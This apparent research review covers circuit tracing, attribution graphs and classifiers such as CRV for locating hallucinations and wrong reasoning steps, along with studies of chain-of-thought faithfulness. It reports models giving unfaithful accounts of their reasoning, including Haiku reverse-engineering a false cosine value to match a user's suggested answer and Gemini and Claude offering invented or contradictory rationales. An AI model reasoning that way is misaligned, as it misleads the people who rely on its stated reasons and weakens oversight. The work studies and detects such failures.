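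If "leap year" has an activation of 3, its edge is −1.8 and the input to "say 28" is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so "say 28" stays off. If the activation is only 1, the edge is −0.6, the input is 1.4, and "say 28" switches on. This graph would attribute the false premise in the tablet problem to a weak leap-year signal, a cause that does not appear in the text.

### Pruning, naming and testing

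A real graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. To find these, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs to each node to add up to 1. In the example where "say 28" switches on, "February" accounts for 2.0/2.6 = 77% of the input to "say 28" and "leap year" accounts for 23%.

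Multiplying these shares along a path gives the strength of the path. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …,

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. If "say 28" supplies half the input to the output token, "leap year" has an influence of 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.12 on the output through that path.

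With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but it makes the graph less complete. The completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

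People then name the features by reading passages in which they are active and checking which output tokens they promote. They group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Both steps depend on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition problem. It isn't possible to check every case of a concept such as an unfamiliar name.

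At this point the graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as predicted. When Haiku had to add 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

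Some of these tests are easy to pass. If attention stays fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another nearly always matches the graph, because both come from the same weights. Changes in the model's output and effects that pass through several features are more informative.

### How recognising a name can lead to an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study why Haiku sometimes invents answers. They first asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku replied to the unfamiliar name with an apology that it could find no record of him. When they instead gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball".

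In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology and has the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that declining is the model's default. A group of "unknown name" features adds to the effect and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

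When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

This account suggests that a hallucination could arise when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question, because recognition alone may be enough to suppress the refusal. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

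In the Karpathy case, several of the features for known entities and known answers were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. In the Batson case, none of the known-answer features were. Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features to see whether the behaviour would follow:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | Haiku names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
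| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes replies with a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Haiku still doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Haiku invents a paper |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features | Haiku eventually refuses |

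Four of the five results fit the account. The last is the most persuasive because the intervention removed a hallucination that had occurred naturally. The failure in the third row shows that the account is incomplete. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

The circuit explains why Haiku answered at all, but doesn't fully explain its choice of answer. According to Lindsey and colleagues, once Haiku had committed to answering, a famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher. A similar misfire might explain why DeepSeek-R1 invented a title for RFC 3866. The familiar form of the name may have suppressed a refusal even though the model didn't know the document. This is only a guess, since DeepSeek-R1 is a different model from Haiku,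 with different training.

### Entity recognition in an independent study

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a separate study, had already linked hallucination to the recognition of names. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features, as a transcoder does, but don't reproduce the computation that leads from one layer to the next. They found directions in the activations that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

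In the conference version of *Do I Know This Entity?*, changing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, which had not yet been trained for conversation, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the training for conversation reused an existing mechanism.

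The agreement between the two studies makes it more likely that entity recognition controls refusals, because the researchers extracted the features in different ways. But Ferrando and colleagues also found that the directions disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the last token. An attribution graph with fixed attention can't show this effect.

This could also explain why activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during their interventions as well. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same, activating those features could not have stopped the model from retrieving facts about Jordan.

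### A false step in a worked calculation

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an error that is closer to the errors found in reasoning traces. A user asked Haiku to work out cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote a cosine beginning with 0.8, although the true value is about 0.755. In the graph, the digit 8 depended on the 4 from the user's message and the 5 from the next step, which showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer by dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

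Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's working consistently ended at the new answer. When they did the same with √64, which the model could calculate, the model always found 8 and ended with the correct answer.

A black-box auditor could also have discovered that the answer depended on the user's suggestion, because changing the suggestion only requires editing the prompt. The graph also shows that the model used the suggestion by dividing it by 5, but not why the model attended to it. Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear idea of what they would find, so the case doesn't show how well the method works on an error with an unknown cause.

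### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues found that, without error terms, the replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, the model in the hallucination case.

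They also compared the influences in the graphs with the effects of removing features from the original model. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, though some of the predicted effects will be wrong.

The local replacement model matches the original model less closely as the effects of a change pass through more layers. The same change made in both models produced effects one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences compounded over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. A graph is therefore less reliable for a long chain of features than for a short one.

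Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is informal and depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap in circuit tracing is that it doesn't explain attention. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that name because it followed the word "Aunt".

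The gap also affects multiple-choice questions, which many tests of hallucination detectors use. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date. In the tablet problem, a graph might likewise show that the 19 in "19 tablets" came from "19 days in all", but not why the model used that number instead of another in the trace.

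Another problem is that a graph normally includes only active features, but a hallucination may happen because the "can't answer" features are *inactive*. The graph for Karpathy's supposed paper would not show them by default. Lindsey and colleagues knew to look for these features because they had compared pairs of prompts, such as the ones about Batkin and Jordan. To explain a new hallucination this way, an auditor needs a similar prompt on which the model behaves differently.

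Error terms can hide the cause entirely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so they could not trace the refusal further back.

Some features are also too specific to support a general explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. The circuits that seem to explain two hallucinations may therefore use different features, even if the underlying mechanism is the same.

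### Why a long trace needs many graphs

An attribution graph explains why the model chose one output token, with all the earlier text taken as given. In the false-premise tablet trace, a graph for "€57" would probably lead back to "19 tablets", which the model itself wrote. Explaining the 19 requires a second graph, for the point where the model first wrote that number. That graph might lead to "9 days in February", and a third graph might lead from there to "28". Only a fourth graph, for the token "28", could show why the model got February wrong.

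If each of the four graphs had an independent one-in-four chance of giving a satisfying account, all four would succeed only once in 256 attempts. The real chance is probably higher, because graphs for similar steps in one trace are likely to succeed or fail together. Still, one failed graph would stop an auditor from reaching the source of the error.

The graphs also grow with the text. At 235 active features per token, a graph at the end of a 20-token prompt starts with about 4,700 features. The Type I traces about RFCs average 1,409 tokens, and a graph at the end of a trace that long would start with about 331,000 features. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so the larger graph would have about 5,000 times as many possible edges.

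Computing time is less of an obstacle because it grows only in proportion to the number of active features. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can also avoid building the full graph by starting from the output and repeatedly expanding the most influential nodes until the graph reaches a set size.

Reading the graphs is the larger problem. In its announcement of the research, Anthropic said that a person needs a few hours to understand a circuit, even when the prompt has only tens of words. At three hours per graph, reading one graph for each of the 53 claims in an average Type I trace would take about 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Reading one for every token would take more than two years. Graphs of longer text would probably take longer to read.

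An auditor could save most of this time by tracing only a few tokens. The resampling methods of Bogdan and colleagues could identify steps that changed the answer, and the auditor could then use circuit tracing to explain why the model wrote them.

### Open tools and later extensions

Researchers outside Anthropic can now apply the method to open models. Anthropic released a free library, *circuit-tracer*, in May 2025, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. The library computes a graph for a prompt, displays it in a web browser, and lets the user change features to test the result. Other researchers can therefore repeat the interventions, which matters because the method relies so heavily on judgement.

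The library works only with models that already have trained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 processor takes about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Researchers can instead use simpler transcoders, which replace each layer separately, but this choice affects the explanation. When the 18-layer model had to match Copenhagen to its country, the simpler version showed a path of seven successive Copenhagen features that the cross-layer version merged into the first layer.

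Extending the graphs to attention is harder. The strength of attention between two tokens depends on features at both, so Ameisen and colleagues propose attributing it to pairs of features, one from each token. With 235 active features at each token, each attention head could have up to about 55,000 pairs for every two tokens. Several heads may also share one task, so explaining each head separately could be misleading.

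Zhao and colleagues train a classifier to judge each step of a reasoning trace from the structure of that step's graph, so people don't have to read every graph.

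## Can a model's circuits reveal a wrong reasoning step?

Measurements of a model's attribution graphs can help rank reasoning steps by how likely they are to be wrong. So far the ranking is strong only on simple arithmetic, and when the threshold is set low enough to catch most errors, most of the flagged steps are actually correct. The main evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), reduces each step's attribution graph to a list of numbers and trains a classifier on examples of right and wrong steps. CRV avoids most of the human labour of circuit tracing but loses most of the explanation that tracing provides.

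### From a graph to a score

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes short step-by-step solutions but is not a reasoning model. They chose it because a reasoning model's searching and backtracking could obscure the computation behind a single step. They trained a transcoder for each of Llama's 32 layers and built each graph at the last token of a step.

The classifier receives three groups of measurements:

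- The first covers size and uncertainty. It includes the number of active features, the number left after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy of the next-token probabilities.
- The second covers activation and influence. It includes how active the features are, how strongly they and the error terms influence the output, and how many features are active at each layer.
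- The third covers shape. It includes the graph's density, its most connected nodes, the number of separate pieces, and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

Density is the share of possible edges that exist. A graph with N nodes and E edges has a density of E / [N(N − 1)], so 50 nodes with 245 edges give 0.1. A gradient-boosted classifier combines all the measurements into a probability that the step is wrong. The classifier is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it.

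These measurements don't capture what any feature means. After the tablet step "February has 28 days", the classifier would receive the number of active features at each layer, but not whether one of them represents leap years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A developer can use a high score to choose which step to examine, but someone still has to study the graph to explain the error.

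Llama generated the solutions, but the graphs come from the replacement model that contains the transcoders. Zhao and colleagues show that the transcoders' training loss levelled off, but they don't report how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as Llama.

### A better ranking with many false alarms

The tests used Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CRV beat all ten baselines on every measure. The table gives the best baseline for each measure in brackets, and the last column is calculated from the other figures:

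| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 | CRV's precision when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9% (58.8%) | 0.97% (0.38%) | 79.2% (88.4%) | 0.24% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% (76.5%) | 28.9% (5.6%) | 37.1% (63.3%) | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% (62.6%) | 14.3% (10.8%) | 79.6% (86.3%) | 7.8% |

For the Boolean task, the precision is

0.002 × 0.95 / (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.792) = 0.24%.

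Out of 10,000 Boolean steps, CRV would flag 19 of the 20 wrong ones and about 7,900 correct ones. Out of 1,000 GSM8K steps, it would flag about 63 of the 66 wrong ones and about 744 correct ones. On both tasks, a step flagged at this threshold is only about 1.2 times as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen step.

The comparison with probes is less favourable to CRV than it looks. The two trained probes had AUROCs of 53% to 56%, and on two of the three tasks they worked best on the token embeddings, which the model produces before its first layer. Each probe received the average of a step's activations, which may blur the relevant signal, although a probe on the last token did slightly worse. In the 2026 streaming study by Lu and colleagues, the older probe SAPLMA scored between 82% and 91% on single steps, so probes can evidently do much better than they did here, although the data were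 different.

The choice of classifier doesn't explain the gap. With logistic regression, the graph measurements gave an AUROC of 89.5% on arithmetic, compared with 54.2% for activations. The headline results also don't come from picking the best classifier for each task, since logistic regression did better than gradient boosting on GSM8K, with 73.8%, and a random forest raised the AUPR on arithmetic from 28.9% to 43.7%.

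### What the classifier may be responding to

Two of the measurements, the top token's probability and the entropy, are ordinary grey-box signals. They can't account for most of the result on arithmetic. As baselines, they scored only about 60% to 62%, and removing the whole group that contains them lowered CRV's AUROC only from 92.5% to 89.6%.

Removing the activation and influence group hurt detection the most, lowering the AUROC to 88.3% and raising the FPR@95 from 37.1% to 49.1%. Removing the measurements of shape hurt it the least, leaving an AUROC of 90.9%. On this task, the shape of the graph added less than the activity of its nodes, although Zhao and colleagues describe what CRV detects as "structural fingerprints" of error. They ran this test only on arithmetic and didn't try each group alone.

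Text length is another possible cue. The transcoders keep at most 128 active features per token at each layer, or 4,096 across all layers. If tokens usually reach this limit, the total number of active features mostly measures how many tokens came before. Zhao and colleagues show this total as one of five measurements that separate correct from incorrect GSM8K steps. Position in the solution matters because they discarded everything after the first error, so a wrong step is always the last one in its trace. Steps with no calculation, such as "Let's solve this step by step", are also always labelled correct, so a classifier could gain some accuracy just by telling introductions from calculations.

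Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues also built each graph at the end of the previous step, before Llama wrote the step being judged. With these earlier graphs, the AUROC fell from 92.5% to 86.0% on arithmetic and from 75.9% to 68.7% on the Boolean task, but on GSM8K it was 70.3% before the step and 70.2% after it. The later graph was better on five of nine measures, though they describe it as better on nearly all. On GSM8K, the classifier may therefore be detecting when Llama is likely to make a mistake, rather than a mistake it has just made. Such a warning could be useful, but it isn't evidence of a flawed calculation in the graph. On arithmetic, CRV kept its lead among expressions with the same number of operators, so the length of the expression doesn't explain its success there.

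The labels for GSM8K are also doubtful. For the two artificial tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which a larger language model and a checking program agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They say they reviewed a substantial subset of these labels by hand, but the review they describe in their appendix covers only Boolean and arithmetic steps. In that review, the language model agreed with people on 84.1% of steps, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26, compared with 0.42 between the human reviewers.

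The language model seems to have labelled too many GSM8K steps as wrong. Llama solved 75.8% of the 1,319 test problems, which leaves about 319 wrong answers. But 6.6% of the 8,737 steps, or about 577, were labelled wrong. Each trace ends at its first error, so if there was one trace per problem, these steps come from 577 different problems. At least 258 of the roughly 1,000 correctly answered problems, or about 26%, would then have a step labelled wrong. In *ProcessBench*, experts found a wrong step in only 3.5% of correctly answered grade-school problems. The solutions came from different models, but the gap is large. Labelling errors could make CRV look worse than it is, or raise its score for reproducing the language model's labelling patterns.

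### Training on one task and testing on another

CRV has to learn from labelled steps, and what it learns hardly transfers. The table gives the AUROC on each task after training on different data:

| Test task | Best baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% |
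| GSM8K | 62.6% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

Only one of the six transfers between tasks beat the best baseline, and two were below chance. Arithmetic and GSM8K both depend on calculation, yet a classifier that scored 92.5% on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graphs. Differences in format, length and labelling between the datasets could also explain the poor transfer.

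Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but lowered performance on the Boolean task by more than ten points. This experiment also doesn't test transfer, since the training data included examples from every test task. A developer who wanted to use CRV on tax calculations or medical questions would probably need thousands of labelled steps of that kind, written by the same model.

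### Two repaired calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing single features. In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), which equals 147. It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The classifier's most important measurements pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer, and the graph led to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When the researchers set the multiplication feature to zero at the point of the mistake, Llama wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and reached 147.

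In a second case, Llama treated the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) as a subtraction from −1, which gave −42. After the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, Llama multiplied 41 by −1 and got the right answer, −41.

These cases show that each feature influenced what Llama wrote next, but not why the errors occurred. A feature in the last layer acts just before the output, so suppressing it may be much like forbidding the word "Multiply", which would leave "Add" as a likely alternative. The reason Llama ignored the parentheses could lie in earlier layers or in attention, which the graph holds fixed.

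Two successes also don't show how often such repairs work. Zhao and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and give no count of failed attempts. A stronger test would apply the same procedure to many errors, compare the chosen feature with other active features, and check whether suppressing it damages correct steps. In the repaired trace, Llama goes on to multiply 7 by 21, so either the researchers had stopped suppressing the feature by then or Llama can multiply without it.

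The cases also give only weak support to the claim that the patterns CRV detects cause errors. The classifier uses averages and counts over a whole graph, but changing one feature tests only that feature's effect, not the effect of the graph's density or of how many features are active at each layer.

### Lines of code as steps

The closest successor applies CRV to computer programs. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, treated each line of code as a step and built its graph inside Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google. The Zhao in this paper is also the first author of the CRV paper, so it extends the method but doesn't replicate it independently. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The AUROCs were:

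| Language | Best baseline | Trained on the same language | Trained on one of the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 51.4% | 79.9% | 53.2% and 55.4% |
| Java | 57.5% | 68.1% | 58.7% and 62.2% |
| C++ | 59.1% | 72.2% | 57.1% and 59.3% |

The results within each language show that the graphs contain some information about errors in another model and another kind of task. The gap over the baselines may be smaller than it looks, because none of them was a probe trained on labelled lines. False alarms also remain a problem, since catching 95% of the wrong lines meant flagging 78% to 81% of the correct ones.

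Classifiers transferred between languages beat the best baseline for each language by less than two percentage points on average, and one did worse. This is close to the earlier result for reasoning tasks, where the patterns were largely specific to one kind of problem. He and colleagues call the transfer robust and suggest that code errors follow universal patterns, but they compare it with only one baseline, the probability of the most likely token, which every transferred classifier beat.

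The two papers also describe the graphs differently. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the measurements in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster within the wider spread of correct ones. The paper by He and colleagues reports the reverse, with correct lines clustered among incorrect ones, but describes this as consistent with the finding by Zhao and colleagues. If the patterns differ this much, a developer can't assume that an unusual graph means an error.

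*CodeCircuit* also reports one repaired error. While writing a binary search, which finds a value by repeatedly halving a sorted list, Gemma produced a line that could make the program loop forever. Suppressing one feature led Gemma to write the correct line. *CodeCircuit* interprets the feature as a "greedy matching" habit, but a single repair can't confirm that interpretation.

### Graphs of answers based on documents

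Other researchers have used internal graphs to check answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. This work tests whether graphs help outside mathematics and code, although the detectors assess whole answers and don't locate a wrong step.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, built attribution graphs for Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining several documents. They merged the features at each token into one node, so the graphs show which tokens influenced which others. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, while those for wrong answers depended more on a few central nodes. A neural network trained on the graphs judged whether answers were correct more accurately than Llama judged its own, with an average improvement of 11.53%. Llama's self-assessment was the only baseline, and it had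 no training on labelled answers. The test set deliberately contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the results don't show how many false alarms would occur if wrong answers were less common.

Guo and colleagues then used their analysis to change the model's behaviour. Wrong answers seemed to draw on the documents before the model had fully processed the question, so the team strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the documents in early layers, then strengthened the link between question and answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions with misleading documents rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is better evidence than a single repaired case because it covers every question in the set. It supports the general diagnosis, but not the explanation of any particular error, and the team did not compare their method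 with other ways of adjusting attention.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of graph. Its method, SIRG, relies on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays the same. For example, if "19 tablets" had a score of 1, the method might assign 0.7 to "19 days" and 0.3 to the question. SIRG uses these scores to link each fragment of an answer to the document passages and earlier fragments that influenced it most. A small language model then reads the fragment with those sources and judges whether they agree.

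The method uses the graph mainly to choose which text to compare, so a person can read the evidence behind each verdict. Hallucinated fragments tended to depend more on what the model had already written and less on the documents. That pattern would be a poor sign of hallucination in reasoning traces, where a sound step such as "19 days need 19 tablets" should depend on earlier steps.

On RAGTruth, Hu and colleagues report F1 scores for SIRG of 76.6% on answers from Llama-7B and 81.8% on those from Llama-13B, compared with 73.5% and 75.9% for the best earlier method. But the F1 scores in their comparison don't all measure the same thing. SIRG's recall rose to 100% when they tolerated more suspect fragments, and they describe this as recall of *correct* answers. SelfCheckGPT's recall must refer to hallucinated answers, because if its 89% recall and 43% precision for Llama-13B referred to correct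 answers, it would have had to accept more answers than the dataset contains. Labelling every Llama-13B answer correct would give an F1 of about 75% for correct answers, so SIRG's 81.8% is a smaller achievement than it seems.

Graphs may also contain signs of hallucination in models that describe images. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers differed on average. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) built its graphs from correlations between neurons instead of attributions, and detected hallucinations better than methods that used only the text. The paper presents this result as evidence that the graphs are informative and does not present its method as a competitive detector.

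### Long traces and cheaper graphs

Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than the baselines and is not meant as a practical verifier. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens with 32 H200 processors, and each reasoning step then requires a new graph with up to 4,096 features. They also leave open whether the patterns hold for larger models or models with other designs.

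It is also unclear whether the graphs would reveal errors in a reasoning model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) built graphs of the features that a model gains when it is trained to reason at length. In one trace, the model proposed an answer of 70 and then wrote "Wait". The features that contributed most to this word simply promoted expressions of hesitation, and the proposed answer had no meaningful influence on them. The graph therefore provides no evidence that the model had detected a mistake in its answer. However, these graphs leave out the computation inherited from the original model, where such a check could have taken place.

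Attention offers a much cheaper graph. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, treat tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges, with no transcoders or attributions. For an edge with attention weight a, they set w = −log a and compute its curvature,

F = 2 − √w · (Σ 1/√w_in + Σ 1/√w_out),

where the sums cover the edges entering the node where it starts and those leaving the node where it ends. Suppose there is one edge of each kind. If both have a weight of 0.5 and the edge between them has 0.1, F is −1.6. If both have 0.1 and the edge between them has 0.5, F is 0.9. Low curvature can therefore mark a weak link between strong ones, although it also falls as the number of neighbouring edges grows.

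Kim and colleagues added these values to four existing step detectors and tested them on *ProcessBench* solutions from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. They used the benchmark's usual score, which combines how often a detector locates an error exactly and how often it accepts a sound solution. ReProbe, which uses the activations of every token in a step, improved the most, from 29.3% to 34.7%. A simple classifier using statistics from the attention graph improved from 32.6%, also to 34.7%. The other two detectors gained less than one percentage point, and one of those gains was not statistically significant.

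Computing the curvature added 18% to the model's forward-pass time. The experiments did not include CRV, so they can't show how much accuracy the method loses by using a graph that takes less compute.

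## Do these attributions show what the model actually did?

These attributions often show only part of what the model did. A reasoning trace can leave out what influenced the answer, and an attribution graph can reproduce a model's output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. Changing the text or the features reveals some of these failures, but usually leaves more than one possible explanation.

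### Four properties of an attribution

An attribution is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. According to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), confusing the two is dangerous, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences. An attribution should also be stable, meaning that a small change that doesn't affect the model's behaviour shouldn't affect the attribution much, and it should help people find errors.

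Each property needs its own test. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers often measure plausibility, by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words people highlighted, or by asking people directly.

A common test of faithfulness is to remove whatever the attribution identifies as important. Suppose an attribution graph identifies two features as the cause of the token "28", which has a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.3 without them, their comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.6. If the probability is 0.8 when only those two features remain, the loss is 0.1, so they are nearly sufficient. The two measures can disagree. If a third feature produces the token whenever those two are missing, removing them has little effect, even though they normally produce it.

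*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such measures "inequivalent" and lists another, which checks whether the contributions add up to the change in output. Methods that guarantee this sum pass automatically. In an attribution graph, the edges into a feature always add up to its input, so this sum is not evidence of faithfulness. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, uses "faithfulness" to mean how closely a transcoder reproduces an MLP block's output. This is another different measure, because a transcoder can match the block's output through a different mechanism.

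To test stability, *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) builds a graph for each of several slightly different prompts and measures how much each feature's activation varies. Testing usefulness requires human participants. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), each student saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats, including plain text and an interactive graph of the reasoning. Some of the solutions contained planted errors.

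### Two plausible answers that contradict each other

One pair of questions shows how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern, and correctly answered no.

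They then asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The same reasoning gives the answer yes, but the model again answered no. Its stated reason was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no to the original 99% of the time and to the reversed version 63% of the time.

Each trace sounds reasonable on its own, but the model can't have applied one consistent rule. The order of the names seems to have influenced the answer, and neither trace mentions it. An auditor who saw only the reversed question would find the faulty argument about continents and might wrongly conclude that it caused the error.

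### How often traces leave out the reason

Many earlier researchers tested faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentioned it. Such tests show that traces can omit an influence, but not how often this happens without a planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used 4,834 pairs of ordinary comparison questions, such as which of two films came out later. The two questions in a pair have opposite answers, and each model answered each question ten times.

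They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points, and the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that bias. The number of pairs in the table is calculated from the published rates:

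| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 652 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 359 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 316 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% | 2 |

The reasoning models had much lower rates of unfaithfulness, and even these may be too high. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the questions, or roughly 97 pairs, are still ambiguous despite their filters. Ambiguity could therefore explain all 18 of DeepSeek-R1's unfaithful pairs. But the test detects hidden influences only when they make the answers contradict each other, so it would miss a model that answers both questions consistently and still gives a false account of its reasons.

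The contradictions might also arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts, in which case the trace might accurately describe reasoning from a false fact. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument. Another 18% involved a change of argument with the same facts, which a difference in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

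More reasoning didn't always help. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its rate of unfaithful pairs. The model sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it wrote longer traces and sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no.

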